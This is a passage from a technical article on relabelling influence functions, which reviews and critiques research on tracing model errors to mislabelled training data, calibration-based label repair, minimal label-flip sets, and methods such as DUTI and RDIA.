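Schioppa and colleagues instead attributed the problem to the length of training. Two training runs on slightly different losses drift apart, and the researchers derived a bound on the distance that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. They tested this by giving 16 training examples extra weight, using BERT, a language model, on film reviews and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The distance grew exponentially even though they kept the batch order and all other randomness fixed. A first-order estimate can't stay accurate for long when the runs separate this quickly.

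To measure how long the estimate stays accurate, they lowered the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples as training continued. For BERT, the estimates predicted the changes well after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and declined steadily. On this view, the estimate predicts the effect of a short period of fine-tuning, and comparing it with full retraining is a mistake.

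For labels, this means changing the label, taking a few training steps from the trained weights and looking at the prediction. T steps with learning rate η act like T terms of the LiSSA series, so they correspond to damping of roughly 1/(ηT). At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, damping of 0.01 corresponds to about 1,000 steps. Very weak damping corresponds to very long fine-tuning, perhaps longer than the estimate remains valid.

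Schioppa and colleagues also ran the only one of these experiments that changed labels. For each wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, gave them all the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. As a baseline, they relabelled random training examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. On the film reviews, relabelling the influential examples corrected far more predictions than relabelling the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was only about 2% higher, with 6% fewer steps.

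This shows that influence can help choose which labels to change, at least with two classes. It doesn't test the relabelling influence, because the method chose examples by the effect of changing their weight and didn't compare a predicted change with an actual one. The new labels could also be wrong. A correctly labelled positive review could become "negative" because that was the test review's correct label.

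### Influence as a shift in the distribution of models

Both of these interpretations start from one trained network. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence using all the networks that the training procedure could produce. Different random seeds give a distribution of predictions for a test example, and changing the data shifts or reshapes that distribution. Influence is a difference between the distributions with and without the change, such as the difference in their means or variances. In a small regression problem, removing one training point changed the average prediction modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

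On this view, the estimate may agree poorly with single retraining runs because those runs are noisy. If changing one example shifts the mean prediction by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, we need about 800 runs with each dataset before the shift reaches two standard errors. If the shift is as large as the standard deviation, eight runs are enough. Flipping a label usually changes the gradient much more than deleting the example does, so we should need fewer runs to detect its effect. This is a good reason to repeat the validation experiments with label changes.

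A label's effect would then be the difference between the average predictions of many runs with the old label and many runs with the new one. Averaging the relabelling influence over several trained networks estimates this difference, but it doesn't show how much the effect varies between runs. Panda and colleagues compare a deletion that always raises accuracy by 0.1% with another that raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The averages are equal, but someone who can train only one model would probably prefer the first. They therefore define an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish models trained with it from models trained without it. For labels, the same test could compare models trained with the old label and models trained with the new one.

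### Differentiating through training

Another option is to drop the assumption of a minimum altogether and differentiate the training steps themselves, a technique called unrolled differentiation. Let r_t be the derivative of the weights after t steps with respect to one training label. It starts at zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a recursion for changes in an example's weight, and the version for labels is

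r_{t+1} = (I − η_t·H_t)·r_t − (η_t/B)·∇y∇θℓ(x, y; θ_t),

where B is the batch size and H_t is the Hessian of the current batch. The last term appears only when the example is in the batch. The first term carries earlier effects of the label forward through later steps. The mixed second derivative therefore enters each time the network sees the example, instead of once at the end. There is no inverse Hessian and no damping, and the result is the exact derivative for that particular run, including its random seed and stopping point.

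The recursion needs little memory, but it requires a Hessian-vector product at every training step and must run separately for each label. Differentiating backwards through training would give the derivatives for all labels at once, but only for one test quantity at a time, and it requires the weights from every step. Sindlinger and colleagues mention two recent methods of this kind, SOURCE (2024) and MAGIC (2025), which may match the effect of deletion more closely. They left both out of their comparison because they don't scale well to many test queries. This limitation matters less when there are only a few important predictions to study.

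Unrolled differentiation also helps explain when the Hessian formula works. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the derivative through training converges to the usual influence formula plus a part that lies in directions where the loss is completely flat. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the derivative and the formula reached about 90% late in training. One condition is that the change in the gradient lies in directions where the loss has some curvature. Label changes meet this condition if the network fits its labels exactly under squared error, because H is then built from the same gradients ∇f that appear in the mixed second derivative. Another condition is that the weights stay bounded. Hard labels under cross-entropy can violate this condition, because without weight decay the weights keep growing once every label is fitted.

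Differentiating through training still gives only a derivative, and a flipped label is a large change. If we train the one-word filter from a weight of zero in very small steps until p = 0.999, the derivative through training predicts that a flip would change the weight by −50. The undamped Hessian formula predicts −100, and the true change is −4.7. When a network has fitted a label this closely, even a more accurate derivative doesn't give the size of the effect, so we have to train with the new label to measure it.

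## Can a wrong prediction be traced to mislabelled training examples?

To blame a wrong prediction on a mislabelled training example, we need to know that the label is wrong and that correcting it would correct the prediction. Retraining with the changed label shows its effect on the prediction, and relabelling influence estimates that effect. Neither shows whether the original label was wrong, so somebody still has to look at the example and judge its label.

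### From a wrong prediction to a list of labels

The search usually starts with a test example the model got wrong. That example's own label is worth checking first, because the model may be right and the label wrong. Adebayo and colleagues cite an inspection of 1,000 random examples from Google's Emotions dataset that found label errors in 30% of them. The search can also start from a measure over many test examples, such as the average loss on all the misclassified ones. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022), a comparison on 22 datasets, uses single test examples to choose which labels to edit, but sets of test examples to look for wrong labels.

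The rest of the procedure follows from the formulas:

1. Choose the quantity f that should go up, such as the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the predicted class, and compute s = H⁻¹∇f once.
2. Estimate how f would change if each training example had each of the other possible labels. With cross-entropy, one forward pass per example covers all classes.
3. Keep the changes that would raise f and sort them by size.
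4. Ask a person to judge the labels at the top of the list, and correct only the ones that are wrong.
5. Retrain on the corrected data, then check the original prediction and the accuracy on other held-out examples.

The inspector should also see random examples from the same classes, without knowing which ones came from the list. Finding three wrong labels among the top 50 is weak evidence that the list picks out mislabelled examples if 50 random examples would also contain about three.

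*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) describes a good way to present the candidates. When the model disagrees with the label on an incoming example, the annotator sees that example next to an influential training example whose label matches the model's prediction. If one of the two labels is right, the other is probably wrong. The same pairing works for a misclassified test example, but the annotator must also be able to say that both labels are right.

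### Influential labels that are correct

In logistic regression, the size of the relabelling influence is the same whether the current label is right or wrong, as with the two copies of one email earlier. The label determines only the direction. The top of the list therefore contains mainly examples labelled as the other class that the model treats as similar to the test example, and many of those labels may be correct.

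A small linear regression shows the problem exactly. We fit a line to six inputs, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, whose correct labels are 0 for the negative inputs and 1 for the positive ones. The model predicts class 1 when the fitted value is above 0.5. In one version of the data, input 3 is mislabelled as 0. In the other, every label is correct, but the test example is an unusual member of class 1 with input −0.5.

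| | Wrong label at input 3 | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Test input (correct class: 1) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Prediction | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Label with the highest score | The 0 at input 3 | The 0 at input −3 |
| Effect of changing it to 1 | +0.27 | +0.22 |
| Prediction after retraining | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Deletion influence of the same example | +0.18 | −0.03 |

The two scores are similar, and in both versions retraining with the new label corrects the prediction. In the clean data, though, the new label is the dataset's only label error. Rechecking the original test example can't reveal this, so the last step of the procedure includes other examples. After the change at −3, the fitted value at input −1 rises to 0.56, so the model now gets that example wrong.

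Deletion influence separates the two versions much better because it includes the residual, which is 0.65 for the wrong label at input 3 and −0.14 for the correct label at −3. The wrong label's deletion influence is also six times the next highest, while its relabelling influence is twice the next highest.

Correctly labelled examples can still rank highest under deletion influence. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* describes a network trained on the original MNIST labels that mistook a handwritten 4 for a 2. Six of the ten most influential training images increased the loss on that 4, and all six were 2s that looked like it.

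Koh and Liang also used deletion influence in a more serious case, which they constructed from hospital records. Their logistic regression used 127 features to predict whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who hadn't, which left three returns among four children, and the model then misclassified many of the children in the test set. They picked one of these errors at random and found that the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it. The problem was harder to see from the model's coefficients, because 14 features had larger ones than the indicator for being a child.

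All four labels were correct, and the errors came from the missing children. Changing labels could still have fixed the predictions. If the model predicted the share of returns among the training children, changing two of the three true returns to "no return" would lower its prediction from 75% to 25%. Putting back the 20 missing children would lower it to 12.5% without falsifying any records. The influence scores revealed the cause of the error, but an inspector who checked only the labels would have found nothing to correct.

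### How often is a high-scoring label wrong?

The answer depends on the test example's surroundings. Suppose that a fraction r of all labels is wrong at random, and that a share q of the training examples similar to the test example truly belongs to its class. The search proposes to relabel the similar examples that currently have the other label. The share of these candidates that is actually mislabelled is

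rq / (rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)).

| Similar examples that truly belong to the test example's class | Candidates with a wrong label, if 20% of all labels are wrong | Candidates with a wrong label, if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 69% | 16% |
| 95% | 83% | 28% |
| 99% | 96% | 67% |

Tracing works best when the test example is a typical member of its class, because a nearby training example with the opposite label is then probably mislabelled. Near the boundary between two classes, where models make many of their errors, the candidates are no more likely to be mislabelled than any other training example. The table also shows that tracing looks much easier in experiments where researchers flip 20% of the labels than it would be in a fairly clean dataset.

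Real label errors aren't random, however, and this could help the search. *Influence Sketching* (2016) describes influence as discrepancy (the residual) times leverage, and argues that both are signs of a wrong label. A large residual suggests that the model doesn't easily fit the label. High leverage means that the example is unusual, and labelling mistakes may be more common on unusual examples. The paper's data were 2.3 million program files labelled "clean" or "malicious" by an automatic system that looked for known signatures, a method that misses a lot of malware. Random flips remove any link between leverage and label error, so experiments that use them can't test the argument about leverage.

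*Influence Sketching* also points out that a ranked list is useful even if influential labels are no more likely to be wrong than others, because the errors an inspector does find will be the ones that affect the model most. This is a good reason to use relabelling influence to decide which labels to check first, but it doesn't show that a high score is evidence of a mistake.

### Tracing a group's calibration error

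Adebayo and colleagues tested that stronger claim in 2023 using label-perturbation influence. They focused on calibration within a demographic group. A model is calibrated for a group if its predicted probabilities match how often the group's cases turn out to be positive. For example, of the group's cases that it gives an 80% probability, 80% should be positive.

They chose this target because group calibration had proved useful in practice. When they flipped random labels in the training or test data, the relative change in calibration error was on average 1.5 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. On a task of predicting income from census data, flipping 10% of the test labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%, even though the model stayed the same. At moderate error rates, training methods designed for noisy labels protected the majority group but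 not the minority group.

The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. With n_m of the n_t test predictions in bin m,

ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n_t)·|conf_m − acc_m|.

Adebayo and colleagues measure calibration error with ten bins. To estimate a label's influence on this error, they replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the calibration error, which requires differentiating the binned error. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) explains that only confidence, one of the error's three components, is differentiable. Accuracy jumps when a prediction changes class, and a bin's contents jump when a prediction crosses the bin's edge.

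One solution is to hold the bins and the accuracies fixed and differentiate the confidences c_i:

∇ECE = (1/n_t)·Σ_m sign(conf_m − acc_m)·Σ_{i in m} ∇c_i.

This is the correct derivative for a very small change, unless a prediction lies exactly on an edge or a bin's gap is exactly zero. However, it depends on the sign of each bin's gap between average confidence and accuracy. If a bin's average confidence is 0.75 and 60% of its predictions are correct, raising the confidences increases the error, but if 90% are correct, it reduces the error. Suppose the model is truly overconfident by 0.02 in a bin with 100 test predictions. The measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.04, so the measured gap has the wrong sign about a third of the time, which reverses that bin's contribution to every label's score. Small groups are most likely to have this problem because they have few predictions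 per bin.

Soft bins remove the jumps by letting each prediction belong partly to every bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a version that sets the shares with a softmax of −(c − bin centre)²/τ. At τ = 0.001, a confidence of 0.79 belongs 88% to the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 and 12% to the next one. As τ approaches zero, the bins become hard again. *Meta-Calibration* also smooths the accuracy, by replacing the rank of the correct class with a sum of sigmoids. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) extends soft bins to whole lists of class probabilities, assigning each list partly to a set of anchor points. Adebayo and colleagues define their metric with hard bins, so their formula, read literally, uses the gradient with bins and accuracies held fixed. They also measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between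 probability and outcome, which is smooth without bins but rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

### Flipped labels among the top 50

For the main experiment, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10–30% of the training labels at random in six classification tasks and trained a model on the result. Four tasks used Californian census data, one used a bank's credit records and one used online comments labelled as toxic or not. They ranked the training examples by several methods and counted how many of the top 50 had flipped labels. To keep the Hessian easy to handle, they used logistic regression for all the influence calculations and compressed each comment to 50 numbers.

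They report a 10–40% improvement over the baselines. An appendix table gives scores for three datasets. The table doesn't name the measure, but it appears to be the same share of flipped labels.

| Ranking | Census | Credit | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-perturbation influence on calibration | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Influence of the example's weight on calibration | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
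| A baseline called "IF-Norm" | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Training loss | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The printed formula can't by itself produce these impressive results for label-perturbation influence. With labels of 0 and 1 and cross-entropy loss, the mixed second derivative for logistic regression is −x, which doesn't contain the label. Adebayo and colleagues flipped labels regardless of x, and a single label hardly affects a model trained on roughly 100,000 examples or more. A ranking by the formula alone should therefore find flipped labels at about their base rate of 10–30%.

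The ranking must have depended on the labels in some other way, most likely through the direction of the flip. Random flips pull a model's probabilities towards 0.5. For example, where 95% of the true labels are 1, flipping 20% of all labels leaves only 77% labelled 1, and a model that fits this share is too cautious on clean test data. Changing a 0 to a 1 there improves calibration, and most of those 0s are mistakes. The earlier table shows that, at a 20% flip rate, 0.69 to 0.83 of the minority-class labels are mistakes where 90–95% of the true labels belong to one class.

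This explanation doesn't account for the advantage over the influence of an example's weight, the quantity behind deletion influence. In theory, that score should have done at least as well, because it contains the same information about direction and also includes the residual, which tends to be larger for a wrong label.

Ranking examples by training loss also did no better than checking 50 at random, of which 10–30% would have had flipped labels. Five other detectors, including cross-validation, scored between 0.09 and 0.31. The loss result is surprising because an example whose label contradicts most similar examples is more likely than average to be wrong, and such examples tend to have a high loss. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that modern models memorise wrong labels, which would make the loss on them small. That can happen in a large network, but a logistic regression with at most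 50 features can't memorise 100,000 random flips. These weak baselines make the reported improvement hard to interpret, and I would not expect the same gap against a loss ranking that worked properly.

### Relabelling without an inspector

Adebayo and colleagues also tried correcting labels automatically. With 20% of the training labels flipped, they ranked the examples by their labels' influence on calibration, reversed the labels of the top 20% and trained the logistic regression for one more epoch. Calibration improved for every group, with the largest improvement in the smallest group, and the average training loss fell.

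Neither result shows that the labels became more accurate. If a share c of the reversed labels had been wrong, the new error rate is 0.4·(1 − c), which is below the original 20% only if c is above one half. At c = 0.7 the error rate falls to 12%, and at c = 0.3 it rises to 28%. The share of wrong labels among the top 50 examples is a poor guide to c, because the top 20% of these datasets contains tens of thousands of examples and precision usually declines further down a list. Training loss falls whenever the new labels match the model's predictions more closely, even if those labels are wrong. An extra epoch on the old labels could also have improved calibration, but Adebayo and colleagues describe no comparison with one.

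They support the scheme with a theorem, which states that relabelling the examples with positive influence on a group's calibration error can't increase that error. The proof combines two earlier results. One comes from Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, who showed that a model with a low loss must be reasonably well calibrated. In the form that Adebayo and colleagues use,

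calibration error ≤ 2·√((L − L*)/κ),

where L is the model's expected loss, L* is the loss of the best possible predictor and κ depends on the loss function. The other is a theorem by Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, which Adebayo and colleagues use to argue that relabelling lowers the test loss. A lower loss gives a lower bound on the calibration error, and they conclude that the error itself is lower.

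That conclusion doesn't follow, because a quantity can rise while its upper bound falls. Suppose half of a group's cases are positive and a model gives every case a probability of 0.5. Its squared loss is 0.25 and its calibration error is zero. A better model gives 0.9 to every positive case and 0.1 to every negative one. The loss falls to 0.01 and the bound falls from 1 to 0.2, but the calibration error rises to 0.1. Liu and colleagues point out that predicting the group average gives perfect calibration but poor predictions.

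The argument that relabelling lowers the loss also has gaps. Kong and colleagues select examples that raise the test loss, whereas Adebayo and colleagues select them by their effect on calibration, and relabelling those examples may not lower the loss. Kong and colleagues also assume that each example affects the test loss independently, and they rely on first-order estimates, which can be very inaccurate when a fifth of all labels change. They relabel examples to improve the model "instead of finding their truth labels", so even a sound version of the theorem wouldn't show that the original labels were wrong.

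Finally, the selection rule must account for the direction in which each label can change. A positive label-perturbation influence means that raising the label would increase the calibration error. This is a reason to change a 1 to a 0, but not a 0 to a 1, which the estimate predicts would make calibration worse.

### Wrong labels in one class

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) tests a different kind of error, in which annotators mislabel one class more often than another. The researchers kept only the 4s and 9s from MNIST, relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s and trained a small convolutional network. For each training image, they averaged the deletion influence over the test images that the network misclassified. They approximated the Hessian by its diagonal, which ignores interactions between parameters.

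At a threshold of 0.5, the scores flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and 0.40% of the correct ones. About 1,190 of the 11,791 images had wrong labels, so the scores flagged roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 42 correct ones. An inspector would therefore find a mistake in about 96% of the flagged images. For one misclassified 9, the ten most harmful training images all had wrong labels.

The experiment's design favours this outcome. All the label errors go in the same direction, so they push many test 9s towards the same wrong prediction, and averaging over those predictions strengthens the mislabelled examples' scores. A correctly labelled 4 that looks like a 9 may harm the predictions on only a few test images. It therefore makes sense to trace a set of wrong predictions together when one suspects a systematic problem. The threshold is harder to transfer to real data, because the researchers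 could see how many flipped labels each value would catch, which isn't possible when the flipped labels are unknown.

The results were weaker for chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, to negative. They trained an 18-layer network and computed the Hessian for its last layer only. Wrong labels again had higher scores on average, but many correct labels scored highly too. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels, and some of the others contained odd patterns or artefacts.

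The researchers consider three out of ten significant because only 20% of the labels were wrong, but 20% is the share of positive cases that were mislabelled. If both diagnoses were equally common, the wrong labels made up 10% of the whole training set and 17% of the images labelled negative. Ten random images with negative labels would then include at least three wrong ones about 22% of the time, so this single X-ray is weak evidence either way. The researchers suggest that the network may not have learned the structure of the images well enough, and that using only the last layer may have made the scores less reliable.

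Both experiments used deletion influence, so the 90% can't be credited to label-perturbation influence. The residual probably explains much of the result on MNIST. If a network fits most of its data well and hasn't memorised the wrong label, a correctly labelled 4 has a small residual and a 9 labelled "4" has a large one. Relabelling influence leaves the residual out, so it may not distinguish mislabelled examples from correct ones as well.

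## Which labels must change to reverse a prediction, and is relabelling better than deleting?

In a large dataset, a single label rarely has enough influence to reverse a prediction, so we need to know how many labels would have to change and which ones. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application and correcting three mislabelled records would reverse the rejection, the applicant has a good argument for contesting the decision. The number of labels also shows how much label noise a prediction can withstand. Once a search has found suspect examples, the owner of the data still has to choose between relabelling and deleting them.

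### The greedy search

Retraining on every possible subset of changed labels is infeasible, so Yang and colleagues use relabelling influence. Their algorithm, for logistic regression with two classes, estimates how much flipping each training label would change the predicted probability of the test example. It sorts the flips by this estimate and adds up the estimates from the top until the total is enough to move the probability across the decision threshold, usually 0.5. It then proposes flipping the labels counted so far, or returns nothing if the total is never enough.

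If the estimates were exact and added up, this would give the smallest possible set, because no other k labels could have a larger total than the top k. The search takes 19 to 300 milliseconds per test example on a laptop processor.

The researchers checked the proposed sets by flipping the labels and retraining the model. They represented text as either word counts or features from the language model BERT.

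| Data | Test examples with a proposed set | Proposed sets confirmed by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 61% | 80% |
| Film reviews | 100% | 72–73% |
| Essay grades | 76–77% | 51–52% |
| Hate speech | 99% | 87% |
| Tweets | 100% | 68–75% |

Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can "always" flip a prediction, but in the body of the paper they write "usually". The results support only the weaker claim. For 39% of the test examples in the loan data, the search found no set of training examples whose relabelling would flip the prediction.

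If retraining confirms that a set of label changes reverses the prediction, that many changes are enough, though a smaller set might also work. A failed attempt is inconclusive because the prediction may have stopped just short of the threshold. It then makes sense to keep the flipped labels, recompute the influences from the retrained model and continue the search, which requires one retraining per round.

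Searching on the probability also distorts the size of the set. At a test probability of 0.9, the probability falls by 0.09 per unit of logit, so the linear estimate of the logit change needed to reach 0.5 is 4.4, but the actual change needed is 2.2. At 0.99, the estimate is 49 instead of 4.6. This may be one reason the search sometimes returns nothing. Searching on the logit avoids this error but not the error from the changing curvature of the training loss. In the earlier ten-label model with nine ones, a search on the logit stops after two flips, but five are needed to bring the probability below 0.5. The search on the probability gets the right answer in that model because the two errors cancel.

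The size of the set, even when roughly estimated, provides information that accuracy and confidence don't. On the hate speech data, some very confident predictions could be reversed by changing only a few labels. When Yang and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the training labels, the average set became clearly smaller, while the model's accuracy barely changed.

### Models for which the search is exact

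In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so sorting the labels by how much changing each one would move the prediction finds the smallest set that could reverse it. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, used this to calculate how many test predictions depend on a small share of the labels. They fitted a ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty, to labels of −1 and 1 and took the sign of the output as the predicted class. The table shows the share of test predictions that changing the right labels could reverse.

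| Data | 0.1% of labels | 1% | 2% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 8.9% | 49.3% | 76.7% | 99.3% |
| Mortgage approval | 6.1% | 38.7% | 66.3% | 100% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.7% | 15.6% | 39.2% | 93.0% |

On these datasets, between 39% and 77% of the predictions can each be reversed by changing 2% of the training labels. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the errors fall on the labels that most affect that prediction.

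Meyer and colleagues also restricted the search to label errors that someone might plausibly suspect. When any 12% of the income labels could be wrong, every test prediction could be reversed. When they allowed changes only to the high-income labels of White people, more than 60% of the predictions could no longer be reversed. A person contesting a prediction should search only among labels that could really be wrong, because a smallest set made up of obviously correct labels is no argument against the decision.

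Sorting is also exact for one kind of neural network. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, rely on the fact that an infinitely wide network trained with a certain loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine. That machine compares examples by their neural tangent kernel Q, which measures how similar their gradients are, averaged over random initial weights. A setting C limits how much any single example can count. The researchers prove that if C is small enough, every example reaches the limit whatever the labels are, and the prediction becomes

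sign of Σ_i y_i·Q(x_t, x_i).

With labels of −1 and 1, flipping label i changes the sum by 2Q(x_t, x_i), so the best possible attack is to flip the labels with the largest supporting terms first. The formula resembles relabelling influence with very heavy damping, which leaves only the similarity of gradients.

With more than two classes, finding the fewest label flips that produce a particular class is NP-hard, but finding the fewest that change the prediction at all takes only polynomial time. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that some correct predictions would stay the same after any 1,000 label flips (2% of the training set). Their network had one linear hidden layer and used features that another network had learned without labels. For a network of finite width w, the guarantee is only approximate, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√w.

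### Smaller sets, but not necessarily wrong labels

Yang and colleagues compared their search with two similar searches for the smallest set of examples to delete. The table uses the better of the two. For the noisy data, they flipped 30% of the training labels and looked only at test examples that the model then got wrong.

| Data | Deletion set, clean data | Relabelling set, clean data | Deletion set, noisy data | Relabelling set, noisy data |
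|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 440 | 67 | 72.6 (63% wrong labels) | 34.5 (34%) |
| Film reviews | 637 | 139 | 3.9 (46%) | 2.1 (38%) |
| Hate speech | 412 | 49 | 125.2 (83%) | 64.0 (87%) |

Relabelling sets are smaller because a flip usually changes the training gradient more than a deletion does. For example, when the residual is 0.15, a flip changes the gradient about 6.6 times as much as a deletion, which matches the ratio of 440 to 67. Yang and colleagues don't report how often retraining confirmed the deletion sets.

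They conclude that relabelling is better at picking out noisy labels and saves inspectors work. Inspectors would have fewer labels to check, but on the loan data only 34% of the labels in the relabelling sets were wrong, barely more than the 30% an inspector would find by picking at random. The share was much higher in the deletion sets, at 63%, because deletion influence includes the residual.

The 87% for hate speech is high because only 11% of the posts were hateful. Flipping 30% of all labels therefore leaves about 78% of the "hate" labels wrong. For a harmless post that the model calls hateful, most of the labels worth flipping are "hate" labels, and choosing among them at random would do nearly as well as the search.

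When nobody checks the labels, relabelling a set in a two-class problem helps only if more than half of its labels are wrong. The same is true of deleting the set, but relabelling changes the number of correct labels minus wrong ones by twice as much, whether it helps or harms. On the noisy loan data, relabelling an average set to repair a prediction would correct about 12 labels and corrupt 23. Deleting an average deletion set would remove 46 wrong labels and 27 correct ones.

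Systematic errors were easier to trace. In another experiment on the loan data, Yang and colleagues gave 40% of the applicants an arbitrary "tag X" and relabelled 90% of the qualified applicants with that tag as defaulters. These false labels made up 60% of the average relabelling set for misclassified test applicants with tag X, and 23% for the other misclassified applicants. If about half of the applicants were qualified, 23% is close to the share of false labels among all "default" labels.

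### Searching with trusted examples

A prediction can be wrong without any label being wrong, so it helps to know which test answers are right and to use several of them together. Work on finding the training errors behind a model's mistakes includes Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu (2016), in *Debugging Machine Learning*. Two years later, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, proposed a method called DUTI, which starts from a few examples whose labels an expert has verified. It looks for the smallest label changes δ that would make a retrained model agree with them. For regression, it minimises

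(average loss on trusted examples) + (average training loss with labels y + δ) + (γ/n)·Σ_i |δ_i|,

where the parameters are always those that training on the labels y + δ would produce. The last term favours changing few labels. The middle term requires the new labels to fit the new model.

DUTI calculates how the parameters respond to a label using the derivative −(1/n)·H⁻¹∇y∇θℓ, which also appears in label-perturbation influence. It recomputes this derivative as the labels change, whereas the greedy search extrapolates from the original model. The training loss also depends directly on the label, and for squared error its direct derivative with respect to the label is proportional to the residual. A label that differs from the model's prediction therefore ranks higher than it would with label-perturbation influence alone.

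DUTI starts with a γ so large that no label changes, then halves it repeatedly. It ranks the labels that change first highest, and stops when it has flagged more examples than the inspector can check. For classification, each label becomes a list of class probabilities, and DUTI flags the example once the original class no longer has the highest probability. With kernel ridge regression, the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

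Zhang and colleagues illustrate DUTI with invented hiring records for graduates of a school of magic. The employer had rejected well-educated applicants from non-magical families, and a model trained on the records reproduced this bias. With only two trusted examples, DUTI flagged many of the biased labels. A search for labels that disagree with their neighbours could easily miss these errors because the biased labels agree with one another, but the trusted examples supply information that the training data lack.

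The flagged labels may not be wrong, though. If the model is too simple to fit a trusted example, or the training set contains nothing like it, DUTI can make the model agree with the trusted example by changing correct labels. So an expert checks the flagged examples before anyone changes them.

### RDIA: relabelling harmful examples automatically

Kong and colleagues' method, RDIA, relabels training examples without an expert. It trains a model and scores each example by how much increasing its weight would raise the loss on a clean validation set. It then relabels every example whose score Φ exceeds a threshold α and retrains the model. With two classes, it switches each of these labels to the other class.

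Because deletion influence is the residual times the label-perturbation influence, the scores for the two operations are closely related:

relabelling influence = −Φ / |residual|,

leaving out the common factor 1/n. The minus sign is there because Φ describes adding weight, whereas deletion takes weight away. Deleting and relabelling push the validation loss in the same direction, but relabelling pushes harder.

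From this, Kong and colleagues derive a theorem that relabelling all examples with positive scores gives a lower test loss than discarding them. Discarding an example lowers the loss by an estimated Φ/n, while relabelling it lowers the loss by an estimated Φ/(n·|residual|), which is larger because |residual| is smaller than 1. Summing the differences over all the harmful examples gives the result.

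The proof assumes that each change in an example's weight is infinitesimal and that the examples affect the loss independently. It then sets the change to 1/n, the example's entire weight, and treats the sum of the estimates as the true change in loss. Real test losses are curved, so a change in the right direction can overshoot.

The spam filter that gives every email the same probability shows how the theorem fails. Suppose four of its ten training emails are labelled "spam", but only a third of the test emails are spam. The filter's probability of 0.4 is slightly too high, so all four "spam" labels have positive scores.

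| Change to the training data | Probability of spam | Estimated test loss | True test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| Delete one spam email | 0.333 | 0.629 | 0.637 |
| Relabel one spam email | 0.300 | 0.618 | 0.639 |
| Delete all four | 0 | 0.579 | infinite |
| Relabel all four | 0 | 0.535 | infinite |

For a single email, deletion gives exactly the right probability and relabelling overshoots. If we follow the theorem and relabel all the harmful examples, the filter never predicts spam. RDIA's threshold α prevents the worst of these errors by leaving examples with small scores unchanged, but the theorem provides no way to choose α.

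#### More than two classes

With K classes, a harmful label could change to any of K − 1 others. RDIA doesn't choose one. If the current label is class m and the model gives class k the probability p_k, the new label vector has 0 for class m and

y′_k = log(1 − p_m) / ((K − 1)·log p_k)

for every other class. With this label, the example's cross-entropy loss at the current parameters equals −log(1 − p_m), which is the loss for the statement "this example is not in class m". For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a current label in the first class, the new label is (0, 0.38, 0.20). Its entries add up to only 0.58, which Kong and colleagues allow. With two classes the rule gives an ordinary flip, and with more the sum is always below 1, so a relabelled example counts for less than a normal one.

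Their theorem for many classes has another gap. It treats the new loss as −log(1 − p_m) for all parameters, but the loss with a fixed label vector equals this only at the original parameters. Influence depends on the gradients of the two losses, which differ. In the three-class example, the "not class m" loss pushes the logit of the second class up three times as strongly as that of the third, while the ratio with the fixed label vector is about 1.5.

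#### Results with noisy labels

Kong and colleagues flipped labels in a set of 11,684 handwritten 1s and 7s and trained logistic regressions. The table gives the test loss, with the number of relabelled examples in brackets.

| Flipped labels | No relabelling | α = 0.01 | α = 0.002 | α = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.025 | 0.024 (6) | 0.021 (71) | 0.090 (530) |
| 20% | 0.257 | 0.044 (1,439) | 0.032 (1,721) | 0.039 (1,804) |
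| 50% | 0.694 | 0.090 (3,626) | 0.052 (4,139) | 0.041 (4,193) |
| 80% | 1.598 | 0.101 (6,140) | 0.047 (6,545) | 0.041 (6,589) |

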